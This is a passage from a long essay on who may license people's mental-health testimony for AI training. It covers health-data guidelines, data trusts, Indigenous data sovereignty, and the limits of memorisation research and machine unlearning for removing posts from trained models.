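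The guidelines mainly cover National Health Service records that researchers use without asking each patient. For these records, the group sets two firm limits. Companies should not receive free text about mental health, even after de-identification, and individual patients' records should not leave secure systems that the health service controls. The group prefers that a company commission a university or health service body to do the research, and that the company see only the results. If a company's own researchers need access, they should work inside the secure system.

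Jones and colleagues set further conditions for companies:

- Involve patients and the public before applying for data, ideally when designing the research.
- State exactly what data the company needs, why it needs it and how the public will benefit.
- Use the data only for the approved project, and never try to identify anyone.
- Publish the results, with a summary in plain language.
- Do not ask for secrecy agreements about access to the data.

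Holders should refuse exclusive deals, include a right to audit in every contract and keep a public register of projects. The group allows companies to make a profit, but a project's main aim must be public benefit.

The free-text rule would bar a company from fine-tuning a chatbot on therapists' notes without patients' consent. Consent would change this, because the group recognises that properly informed people may agree to any use. The rule about secure systems is harder to apply to training, because staff can check a table of results before it leaves the system but can't inspect millions of weights in the same way to see whether a patient's words are recoverable.

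The guidelines are not binding, but the Mental Health Platform, a British research network, draws on them in its *Industry Alliance Membership Policy* (2026), which sets the rules for companies that work with the network. In July the network announced that it and DATAMIND would set up a lived-experience working group on collaboration with industry.

### Why pilot trusts stalled

The Open Data Institute ran three pilots with British government support in 2018 and 2019, on city data in Greenwich, the illegal wildlife trade and food waste. The pilots clarified what organisations need before they will share data, but they produced reports rather than working legal trusts. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to oversee data from a new waterfront district. Critics objected that a company with plans for the data was designing its own overseer. Sidewalk dropped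 the proposed trust in autumn 2019, when it agreed revised terms with the public agency Waterfront Toronto, and abandoned the whole project in May 2020.

The Data Trusts Initiative, which grew out of Delacroix and Lawrence's work, then supported three more pilots. One was for residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, one for families in a Scottish birth study and one for patients' records at general practices. These came closer to the original idea because they started with the people the data described. Much of the work was preparation, such as asking people what they wanted and finding a suitable legal form, and none of the pilots appears to have become a large trust that bargains with companies.

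A lack of legal authority was one obstacle. Trustees who cannot take over members' data rights have little to bargain with, and a data holder that already has a broad licence has no need to negotiate. This also makes recruitment harder, because people have little reason to join a trust until it has power, and it gains power only when many people join. Delacroix and Lawrence foresaw that the first people to sign up would be those who already knew about data and were least vulnerable.

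Funding is probably the hardest problem for a trust that holds testimony. A grant can pay for the legal design, but trustees need staff, insurance and lawyers for as long as the data exists. If licence fees pay these costs, the trustees depend on granting licences. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the public should pay for trustees' work, as it often does for doctors'. Public funding would remove most of the pressure to grant licences.

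Health bodies have also lost public confidence by being vague about companies' access to data. Jones and colleagues write that England abandoned care.data, a plan to pool patients' records, and paused a later plan, partly because commercial access was unclear. A trust that puts off deciding about AI training could lose members for the same reason.

### A trust of 20,000 members receives a request

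Suppose the woman had posted on a small British forum run by a charity, and the forum's 20,000 members had set up a trust. The members have assigned copyright in their posts to the trustees, and the charity has agreed not to license anything itself. Four of the seven trustees are elected members, and the others are a clinician, a lawyer and an accountant. A company asks to fine-tune a support chatbot on the forum's 400,000 pairs of messages and replies. The figures are invented.

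The trustees publish the request in plain language and give members six weeks to vote. Of the 20,000 members, 3,600 vote, and 2,300 of them say yes. That is 64 per cent of the votes but only 11.5 per cent of the membership, so under the trust's rules the result only allows the trustees to negotiate. Each member must then agree before the company can use her posts, and 6,000 (30 per cent) do. If people decide independently, both halves are available for 9 per cent of pairs (0.3 × 0.3). This leaves 36,000 pairs, slightly fewer than Kim and colleagues used to fine-tune LLUMI.

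Under the licence, the company may train one named model for emotional support. It may not use the posts or the model to screen applicants for jobs or insurance, and the chatbot may not claim to have lived through anything. The company trains the model on the trust's servers and adjusts only a small set of added weights. The trust owns these weights and keeps them on its servers, where the chatbot connects to them. This costs more than sending a file, but it lets the trustees switch the model off themselves.

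Twice a year, an independent auditor compares the list of training examples with the list of members who agreed. The auditor also gives the model the openings of distinctive posts to see whether it completes them word for word. The company never has its own copy of the posts, so the auditor does not have to search the company's computers for one.

At the average price implied by Reddit's licences, about 1.2 cents a text, these 72,000 texts would bring in less than $900. The trust can cover its costs from fees only if the company will pay far more for permission and careful selection. If the company paid £60,000 a year, and the trust spent £20,000 on audits and £25,000 on administration and legal advice, £15,000 would remain. Divided among the 6,000 members, that would be £2.50 each, so the trustees would spend it on training and supervision for the forum's moderators instead. The trustees'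 own pay would be the same whether or not they approved a licence.

In March the woman withdraws her posts. The trustees remove them from the training file that day, along with the pairs in which other people answered her. The model still reflects them until July, when the company retrains it from the original starting model without her posts and the trust deletes the old weights. In an urgent case, such as when she is frightened and four months is too long to wait, the trustees could pause the chatbot or pay for earlier retraining, but a pause would leave people who rely on it without support.

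The next year, an insurer offers to buy the company. A clause that only forbids the company to transfer the licence might not help, because if the insurer buys the shares, the licence stays with the same company. The trustees therefore included a clause that ends the licence on any change of control unless they approve the new owner. They refuse to approve the insurer and disconnect the chatbot. Bankruptcy would be less predictable, since American courts often decline to enforce clauses that end a contract just because a company has become insolvent. The trust is in a stronger position because it owns the model's weights, so the company cannot sell them.

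### Low membership, unrepresentative trustees and scraped copies

The trust in this example might never attract 20,000 members. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest enrolling people in a publicly funded default trust unless they opt out, as some countries do with pensions, though they warn that this is paternalistic and needs regular review. A default trust for testimony should have only protective powers, such as objecting to scraping and enforcing deletion, so that nobody finds that a trust they never chose has licensed their account of a suicide attempt. A forum can also offer trust membership when people register. In the example, 6,000 willing members were enough for a useful training set, although they would have little influence over a company the size of Reddit.

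Trustees may also fail to represent the members. The duty of loyalty doesn't prevent this, because an honest, prudent trustee can still misunderstand what a 17-year-old who self-harms would want. British MindKind participants worried about loud minorities, and elections favour confident people with time to spare. It would help to choose some trustees by lot from willing members, pay them, and reserve a place for someone who reads the forum but rarely posts. When a request concerns a particular group, such as members with bipolar disorder, the trustees could require that group's separate approval. Some communities will want a steward whose authority comes from their own law and customs, as in Māori guardianship of data.

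The most serious objection is that if the trustees refuse a developer, it can use scraped copies instead. A trust cannot recall posts that crawlers have already taken. It can make scraping riskier by suing for copyright infringement and by helping thousands of European members object at once. It can also offer things a scraper doesn't get, such as clear permission, new posts and members who will test the chatbot. These may persuade a health service or an established company, but a small developer abroad could ignore them all.

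A trust has the most power over testimony that outsiders can't copy, such as helpline messages, posts in closed forums and unpublished recordings. A public forum could gain some of that power by requiring people to log in to read posts, but this would shut out people who find it through a search engine, as closing r/SuicideWatch would.

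## Indigenous data sovereignty and what others can take from it

Indigenous peoples claim authority over data as part of their right to govern themselves, so unlike a data trust's authority, theirs doesn't depend on people joining. Te Mana Raraunga, New Zealand's Māori Data Sovereignty Network, defines Indigenous data sovereignty as data being subject to the laws of the nation it comes from, whereas "data sovereignty" usually means that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. Under the network's definition, a recording of a Māori elder would stay under Māori authority even on a server in Virginia.

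### Why the right belongs to a people

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the declaration is fundamentally about collective rights. Article 31 covers a people's right to control its cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and the intellectual property in that heritage. Māori also rely on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement with the British Crown, which upholds their authority over taonga, or treasures. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and tribal leaders regard data as one too.

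The claim also responds to a long history of outsiders taking knowledge from communities and describing them in ways they could not correct. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) relays the complaint that data on Indigenous people focuses on five Ds: disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference. Data sovereignty therefore includes obtaining data as well as withholding it. During the pandemic, Māori tribes used vaccination figures from their own data platform to decide which neighbourhoods to visit. According to *Data Justice Stories* (2022), the Australian collective Maiam nayri Wingara also asserts a right not to take part in data projects that breach its principles.

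The right belongs to a people, so de-identifying the data does not end it. Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* define Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments. If the woman on r/SuicideWatch were Māori, her post would still fit this definition after her username was removed, and after her death.

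A collective right can also conflict with the wishes of the person who spoke. The University of British Columbia's *OCAP Video Transcript* (2023) describes principles under which First Nations people in Canada own information both individually and as a community. Under the Māori principles, individual and group rights should be balanced, but the group's rights will sometimes prevail. If the woman wanted her post to train a chatbot and her tribe objected, the tribe might overrule her, which would be a real loss to her. Supporters of the collective right could answer that her story is partly her family's, and that a model might keep imitating how her people grieve long after she had changed her mind.

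### What the principles ask of a developer

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2019 *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* respond to the open data movement, whose FAIR principles ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The alliance objects that the FAIR principles encourage sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. Carroll et al. (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, name secondary use of data as one of the concerns behind CARE.

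The middle column below summarizes the definitions in LINCS's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The last column applies them to a developer who wants to train a support chatbot on a people's testimony.

| Principle | What it asks | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data systems should produce fair outcomes for Indigenous peoples | Agree before training on what the people will get, such as free use of the model |
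| Authority to control | Others should recognise and strengthen peoples' authority over their data | Ask the people's own governing body, and accept a refusal |
| Responsibility | Those who work with the data should build respectful relationships and support self-determination | Help members of the community learn to run and check the model |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern | Judge possible harms by the community's values, throughout the model's life |

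The ethics principle also covers future use. According to Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles*, the record accompanying the data should state where the data came from, why people gave it, and any limits on secondary use, including questions of consent. Developers often lose such records when they combine many sources into one training file.

First Nations developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) has looked after them since 2010. Ownership means a developer who pays for a copy of the data does not acquire the community's rights in it. Control covers who uses the information and on what conditions, so a developer would need approval for each model. Access means First Nations can obtain information about themselves wherever it is, including in a company's training set.

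Possession is the hardest principle for a developer to meet. If a First Nation keeps the data on its own machines, the developer has to train the model there. But fine-tuning puts some of what the data contains into the model's weights, so the First Nation would have to hold the weights as well as the recordings to satisfy the principle fully.

Te Mana Raraunga published six principles in 2018, which the University of Auckland's *Māori data sovereignty* summarises. They overlap with CARE, but are more specific about place and relationships:

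- Rangatiratanga, or authority, includes control over reuse. Māori data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible, so a developer would need a good reason to send it to a foreign cloud service.
- Whakapapa, or relationships, requires a developer to keep track of where data came from and in what context.
- Whanaungatanga, or obligations, makes the developer accountable to the group as well as to each speaker.
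- Kotahitanga, or collective benefit, includes building Māori skills, so hiring only outside engineers would fall short.
- Manaakitanga, or reciprocity, calls for respect and consent.
- Kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, lets Māori restrict uses that conflict with their ethics, even if each speaker has agreed.

### Te Hiku Media's recordings and models

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and media organisation in New Zealand's far north, has put these ideas into practice. It dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. Its presenters interviewed elders who were native speakers of Māori, so that listeners could hear the language of the region. The station later digitised thousands of hours of audio. Its staff found transcription slow, so they decided to teach computers to do it, as the station recounts in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*.

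Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. The station began with elders but needed many more voices, so its Kōrero Māori campaign asked people to read phrases aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. This produced over 300 hours of labelled speech. The station collected it under a licence that allows use only for the benefit of Māori, so contributors could know the purpose and limits before they spoke.

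Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the first model learned from nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. The team then trained another from scratch for people who switch between Māori and New Zealand English. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, has fallen from 27 per cent to 10 per cent since the first version. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026), an article in IEEE Spectrum, gives accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. The architecture has about 120 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the large versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

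Te Hiku also controls how it tests its models. Duncan and colleagues found only four speakers in the Māori section of FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test, and two of them had poor pronunciation. They built their own test with 37 speakers. Its most important part uses native speakers born before 1930, whose speech the community most wants to restore. When a newer model did better on those elders but slightly worse on some younger speakers, the team accepted the loss. The newer model also scored worse on FLEURS. LLUMI's developers, by contrast, left the final judgment to paid outsiders.

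To protect the community's sovereignty, the station does not publish its test, so outsiders can't easily check the error rates. It does work with others who build Māori speech tools.

These are language recordings rather than accounts of suffering. Some elders in the test talk about their upbringing and about going to war, but the station recorded them mainly for how they spoke, and most contributors to the campaign only read out phrases. Their willingness to be recorded is weak evidence that people would record accounts of abuse on the same terms. The project does show that a community can state its conditions first, still gather enough data for a useful model, and keep both the data and the model.

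*Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) applies data sovereignty to much more painful material, the records of missing and murdered Indigenous people. It recommends that researchers consult tribal nations about collection, let the community decide how long anyone keeps the data, and guarantee the tribes lasting access. One advocate wanted Indigenous "data keepers" because "These are people". Families may badly want investigators to see the records, so refusal is not the main aim. An Indigenous-led organisation that holds such data invites advocacy and investigative agencies to apply for access, and asks what they need and how they will use it. In the dispute over Canada's residential school records, by contrast, the Supreme Court let each individual survivor decide what would happen to their own file.

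### Guardianship in place of ownership

Te Hiku calls itself the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings and does not claim to own them. Its Kaitiakitanga licence commits it to manage the data and any tools it builds from them under tikanga, or Māori custom. Any benefit must go back to the source of the data.

Outsiders must sign a binding agreement before they can use the speech tools through an API, which lets their software send audio to Te Hiku's models. According to Kukutai, the agreement prohibits surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and any other use inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription tool, also forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this rule, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the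 tool and train a competing model on the transcripts.

Te Hiku Media applies the same principle to its users. Under its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit recordings remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its service, a choice that Reddit's terms do not give its users.

Te Hiku restricts access to its data because equal access would mainly benefit large technology companies, which have plenty of money and computing power to exploit open data, while most Māori have neither. The drawback is that a small Indigenous group elsewhere also has to ask before it can build on Te Hiku's work, although Te Hiku Media says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that it gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities.

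The licence also shares a weakness with Reddit's terms, since Te Hiku describes it as a work in progress that will change as the station sees fit. Contributors have to trust that the changes will be good. But unlike Reddit, which answers to shareholders, Te Hiku answers to five tribes that have their own ways of holding it to account.

### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 and let anyone download it. According to Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, OpenAI had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio was 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than three times the amount of labelled speech that Te Hiku used for its first model.

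Members of Te Hiku's language technology project responded in the essay *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, picked out its main questions, which are where OpenAI got Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something new from the data and release the result to the world.

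OpenAI could argue, with some justification, that the audio was on the open web, that nobody owns a language, and that a free tool helps Māori speakers too. The experts in Chandran's report accept that such technology can help revive languages, but they warn that harvesting data without consent risks abuse and distorts the culture. Duncan and colleagues also worry that errors in widely shared datasets harm the language because anyone can reproduce them. OpenAI could have asked, since Māori already had an organisation able to discuss terms.

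Soon afterward, mmitchell posted *Māori language governance & removal* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposing that OpenAI work with Māori on how others may use their data, then retrain Whisper without the language. The reply was that the discussion was attached to an English-only version and that the question should go to the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI had agreed, copies of the old model would have remained on other people's computers.

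By 2026 the dispute had spread beyond Whisper. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all write fluent Māori, and IEEE Spectrum's article attributes this to text and audio that companies scraped without permission. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, concedes that the companies can build models that work well, but objects that Māori had no input and do not own the result.

### A synthetic voice with three tribes behind it

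Keegan and his master's student Kingsley Eng have built an alternative, a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded one speaker, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa, who agreed to be its source. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, though such systems are often said to need hundreds of hours. They tried three open-source designs and chose Piper, which can run offline on a local machine.

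The voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. Keegan and Eng also asked 68 fluent speakers to tell the human recordings from the synthetic ones, and the listeners were right 65 per cent of the time. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, and a few of them got it wrong.

Google paid for part of the work with an unsolicited gift (University of Waikato, *A voice for the future*, 2025). The company set no conditions and took no stake, and the money allowed the team to pay Katipa fairly. Catalyst IT, a New Zealand firm, donated a year of hosting and computing. However, a community that needs a new donor every year is less independent than the word "sovereignty" suggests.

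Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, as "a treasure that's been handed down through her ancestors", and she protects it for her grandchildren. He has therefore not released the model publicly. As of May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, because he thought they should be its guardians, not the university.

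This case is closer to testimony than a collection of phrases from 2,500 people is, because the model imitates one recognisable woman. If only Katipa's consent were required, nobody could decide about her voice after her death. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) reports that Keegan sees a "clear possibility" of reviving the voices of others if enough recordings exist. A guardian that outlives a survivor could refuse to let a company do this with the survivor's testimony. It is still unclear how the three tribes would settle a disagreement among themselves.

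### What the principles can do against a scraper

Te Hiku's agreement binds those who sign it. If a user of the API starts building a Māori dataset, Te Hiku can cut off access the same day and sue for breach of contract, although suing abroad is expensive. The agreement does not bind a developer who copies audio from a public web page without signing it. Te Hiku could still claim copyright in recordings it made, subject to the exceptions for AI training, but not in the language itself.

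The surest way to protect recordings is to keep them off the open web, but in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku warns that communities which withhold knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from their own people. About 84 per cent of the members of its five tribes live outside the far north and depend on getting the material online.

International law offers little direct help. The UN declaration is not a treaty, and a tribe can't sue a company in California under it. Its legal force depends on what each country does. Canada passed a law in 2021 that commits the federal government to aligning its laws with the declaration. New Zealand's coalition government said in 2023 that the declaration has no binding legal effect there.

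Kukutai wrote in 2024 that New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act recognised no collective right to privacy. Both still appear to be the case. Some public bodies have adopted parts of the principles as policy. For example, Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that a government design lab uses the Kaitiakitanga licence with Te Hiku's permission and includes the licence's conditions in its images, reports and videos. Such policies bind an agency's own staff but not a foreign developer.

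Technical standards also rely on voluntary compliance. Traditional Knowledge labels are digital tags that state what a community expects of users. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached them to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels help archivists who want to respect the community's wishes, but Kukutai acknowledges that they are not legally enforceable. A recommended practice from the engineering association IEEE for recording the provenance of Indigenous data is voluntary too. If a crawler strips out the labels, developers who later use the data won't see what the community expects.

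That leaves persuasion and public pressure. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which has strict rules against unauthorised data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete material somebody had improperly extracted from it. A well-organised community can at least notice the extraction and demand deletion, but members of a scattered forum may never find out that their material was taken.

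### Whether other communities can claim the same authority

The best reason for others to borrow the Indigenous principles is that they recognise a community's interest in how its members speak and support one another, which privacy law does not. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* already recommends them for research with marginalised groups in general, and Imperial College London refers to "Indigenous and marginalised communities". *Extending the CARE Principles*, an essay from a Ukrainian university, proposes applying them to displaced people and civilians under occupation, whose data could expose them to repression.

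The objection to borrowing these principles is that it can separate them from the claim to self-government that gives them force. A Māori tribe says that it governed itself before the state existed and never gave up that authority, a claim that forum members do not make. If every group with an interest in data claims sovereignty, a company could set up an advisory panel and call that sovereignty too, and the dispute over land and treaties would be overlooked. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) adopt the word for disabled people while conceding that borrowing a concept cannot replace decolonisation. They also change its meaning, using "relational sovereignty" for a disabled person's power to decide when to rely on others and on what terms, which is closer to individual consent than to the authority of a people.

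Outside Indigenous nations, psychiatric survivors probably have the strongest case for similar control over their data. They are people who have been through psychiatric treatment, often against their will, and who organise politically around that experience. They share a history of confinement, and the state can still detain and treat people without their consent. They have had their own organisations since the 1970s. This gives them a good claim to a say over their hospital records, which others wrote and many survivors never agreed to. But they have no government, and many former patients value their treatment and would reject the name "survivor", so a survivor organisation can speak with authority for its members but not for everyone who has been on a psychiatric ward.

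Disabled people have gone further in practice. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations for people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each was putting together 400 captioned photographs to help AI systems portray its members better. The members had reason for caution, since people have used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. The researchers interviewed a project leader from each organisation for about 90 minutes, ran a webinar on copyright and data, and had the organisations assemble licences from adaptable Creative Commons clauses. The licences could exclude whole industries and require safeguards and respectful portrayal.

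The exercise made the choices easier to understand, but participants still worried about who would monitor and enforce the terms. Each organisation had also agreed, at the project's request, to publish its dataset openly, so it could only set conditions on the release. The project leaders, two of whom belonged to the communities they represented, made all final decisions about what went into the data. An organisation can reasonably work this way with photographs its members chose to supply, but it would need a much clearer mandate to license their accounts of abuse.

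Disability also has no agreed definition. Surveys use competing ones, which leaves millions of disabled people uncounted, according to *Disability data futures* (2024). Whoever picks the definition partly decides who gets a vote. The problem is worse on a forum, because anyone can join in a minute under an invented name. If r/SuicideWatch held a vote on AI training, a developer's employees could join and vote. Requiring voters to have been members for a year would keep them out, but it would also exclude people who had just started posting there for support.

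The boundaries of Indigenous communities are also hard to draw. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* notes that New Zealand has more than 100 iwi, with their own dialects and knowledge. One woman's voice concerns three of them. But Indigenous communities can draw on descent, tribal institutions and custom to decide who belongs and who may speak. Other groups have to create such rules, and should claim less authority until they do. A survivors' organisation or a forum could publicly object to a use of testimony on behalf of a wide community, because a mistaken objection can be reversed. It should license only the accounts of people who have joined and agreed, and whoever decides for them should owe them something like a trustee's loyalty.

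A community can use some of Te Hiku's methods without claiming sovereignty. A forum could publish its conditions before it collects anything, keep its model on its own machines and write its own test. Members who have been through a crisis could choose a hundred difficult posts, agree on what a good reply to each would do, and keep the test private. Developers could still scrape the forum, but they would need its cooperation to find out what its members thought of the resulting model.

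## Removing testimony from a trained model

A forum that discovers its posts in a training set will probably ask the developer to remove them. The developer can delete them from the file in seconds, but this won't change the model's answers, because training has already used the posts to adjust the weights and the software that runs the model never opens the file.

The developer can't subtract one post's effect either. During fine-tuning, the software averages the adjustments for a small batch of examples, applies that average to the model's weights, and calculates the next batch's adjustments from the new weights. If the woman's post was in the tenth of 600 batches, every later adjustment depended on weights that her post had helped change. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) therefore warns against thinking of a model as a database.

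Most posts only slightly change how likely the model is to use certain phrases. But training sometimes makes a passage so probable that the model can reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

### How much fine-tuned models memorise

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned several models on up to 5,000 examples from public datasets, for up to eight passes. They counted an example as memorised if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly when given a short opening. The rate was 12.2 per cent for Pythia 2.8B, 17.0 per cent for Mistral 7B and 25.7 per cent for Llama 3 70B. LLUMI also began as a Mistral model with seven billion weights, but its rate may well be lower, because Kim and colleagues used far more examples and trained only a small set of added weights.

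Memorisation rose steeply in the first few training passes, often before the models reached their best performance, so stopping when performance peaks is not enough to prevent it. Stopping earlier, when partial matches became common, cut the rate for the largest model to 11.6 per cent. Penalising excessive confidence in particular phrases cut it to 7.4 per cent. Both measures reduced performance somewhat.

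Hospital records are closer to testimony. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They then checked its output for runs of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that matched the original record. The match rate was 2.3 per cent when the model was given a short piece of the record and 28.2 per cent with a long one. Before fine-tuning, the rates were zero and 7.2 per cent.

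The team deliberately left identifiers in the records to see how many the model would reproduce. Across 10,000 responses, it reproduced 3,192, mostly dates and ages but also 901 names. De-identifying the records would not have removed all the sensitive information. In 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the records, reviewers found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of an identifier, including 19 mentions of substance use and similar histories and two of family trauma.

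Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, placed email addresses and phone numbers in training data between one and 50 times. They recovered 16 per cent of those that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared 20 times from a one-billion-weight Llama model. A Gemma model of similar size yielded almost none of those that appeared ten times and 62 per cent of those that appeared 50 times, so a number of repetitions that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

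Much of what models memorise is harmless. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found that 45 per cent of memorised passages recurred across many patients' notes. On a forum, the equivalent might be "you are not alone". But among passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5 per cent appeared in several of that patient's notes. People in distress also repeat themselves. A member who has told the story of one night in 20 threads is at greater risk than someone who told it once, and a forum with a few very prolific members, such as Robin, may contain many such stories.

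### Retraining without the withdrawn posts

The strongest remedy is to go back to the model as it was before it was trained on the testimony and retrain it without the withdrawn posts, so that they cannot affect the new weights. An auditor with access to the developer's records can check this by comparing the list of training examples with the list of withdrawals. People who ask for their testimony to be erased will rarely have that access.

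Retraining a large general model can take months on thousands of chips, and no company will do that for one person. For a fine-tuned model like LLUMI, the developer has to repeat only the fine-tuning, but this doesn't remove anything the base model had already learned. Mistral has not published the base model's training data, so nobody outside the company can say whether it also included posts from r/SuicideWatch.

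Even perfect retraining doesn't guarantee what the new model will output. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may still produce something close to the removed text because it has learned from similar material. Other members may have quoted the woman's post in their replies, and her sister may have written about the same night elsewhere. Somebody has to decide whether to remove those texts too, and the people who wrote them may want them kept.

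### Training on separate shards

Sharded training, of which the best-known version is SISA (2021), reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers. When someone withdraws their testimony, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model at each stage, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the withdrawn text was added.

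Sharding gives as strong a guarantee as full retraining, and an auditor can check it in the same way, but it worsens performance and takes more resources to run. *SoK* (2026) explains that more shards reduce the retraining needed for each withdrawal but leave less data for each model and more models to maintain. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that every question has to go through all of the models. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such schemes are rarely practical for modern language models.

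Sharding methods are more practical for fine-tuning, where each shard can have its own small set of added weights on top of one shared model. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) merged up to 2,500 separately tuned models into one. Removing a person's data took up to 250 times less computing than with other merging methods.

Forum posts are hard to divide into shards because sharding works best when everything a person wrote is in one shard. If the developer sorts by thread, a member who replies to everybody will have posts in every shard, and all of them must be retrained if she withdraws. Sorting by author separates posts from their replies. Sorting by forum, or by sections that share few members, would avoid most of both problems.

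### Approximate unlearning

Unlearning methods adjust the finished weights instead of retraining the model. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, making the model worse at predicting the withdrawn text. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on other text so that the model stays usable. This takes far less computation than retraining a large model. Some methods for simpler models have mathematical guarantees, but Bogen and colleagues note that these seldom carry over to models that generate text. Most methods for language models only make unwanted output less likely.

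Several studies have found that "forgotten" content can return. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless text brought it back, and the text's sentence structure mattered more than its topic. After one model had undergone gradient ascent, a few updates on text with a similar structure restored the missing words, while training on text about the same topic restored nothing. Thousands of posts on a support forum have much the same structure, so a developer who removed the man's reply and then trained on next month's replies might partly undo the removal without knowing it.

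Compressing a model can also undo the removal. Developers often store each weight less precisely so that a model fits on cheaper machines. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that this undid the removal of specific texts more than the removal of hazardous knowledge, and a teller's request concerns specific texts. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that mostly withstands compression. After compression, the score for word-for-word recall stayed below 1 for books but rose from 1.1 to 5.8 for news articles.

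Some newer methods also hold up better under further training. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model still answered only 3 per cent of questions about the removed facts after more fine-tuning. When the researchers tried hard to bring the facts back, the figure reached 15 per cent after 1,000 training steps. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that removed knowledge did not return when a model treated with a successor to that method went through harmless further training. Unlearning therefore does not always fail, but these tests used facts with right and wrong answers, so they cannot show whether a model still comforts people partly as the man did.

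Unlearning can also damage what the model learned from other people. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) examined 12 methods on four models, measuring how much each method changed the weights' sensitivity to the target text and to related text that the model should keep. On one Llama model, a method called RMU changed sensitivity to the target text by 7.1 per cent and to the related text by 6.0 per cent. A variant of RMU affected the related text slightly more than the target, and three other methods hardly affected either. In a support model, the related text would be other members' accounts of similar experiences, including those of people who were glad to contribute.

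Checking that testimony has been removed is the weakest part of the process. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a check involving the person who asks for removal, the company that performs it and an auditor. The auditor can test the model's answers or inspect its weights. Testing answers is easier, but in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), models constructed for the study passed several such tests even though the computation behind the original knowledge was intact. A certificate based only on the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a teller's testimony has been removed.

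### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's reply and blocks it if it matches something on a list. The developer can install one the same day at little cost, so it is a sensible stopgap during retraining. But the filter removes nothing from the weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without it. An auditor can confirm that the filter blocks particular sentences, but not that it will catch every paraphrase.

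A filter must also detect the woman's three sentences to stop the model from repeating them, so the developer must keep the sentences, or at least a coded fingerprint of them, after she has asked for their deletion.

### Limiting what training can take in

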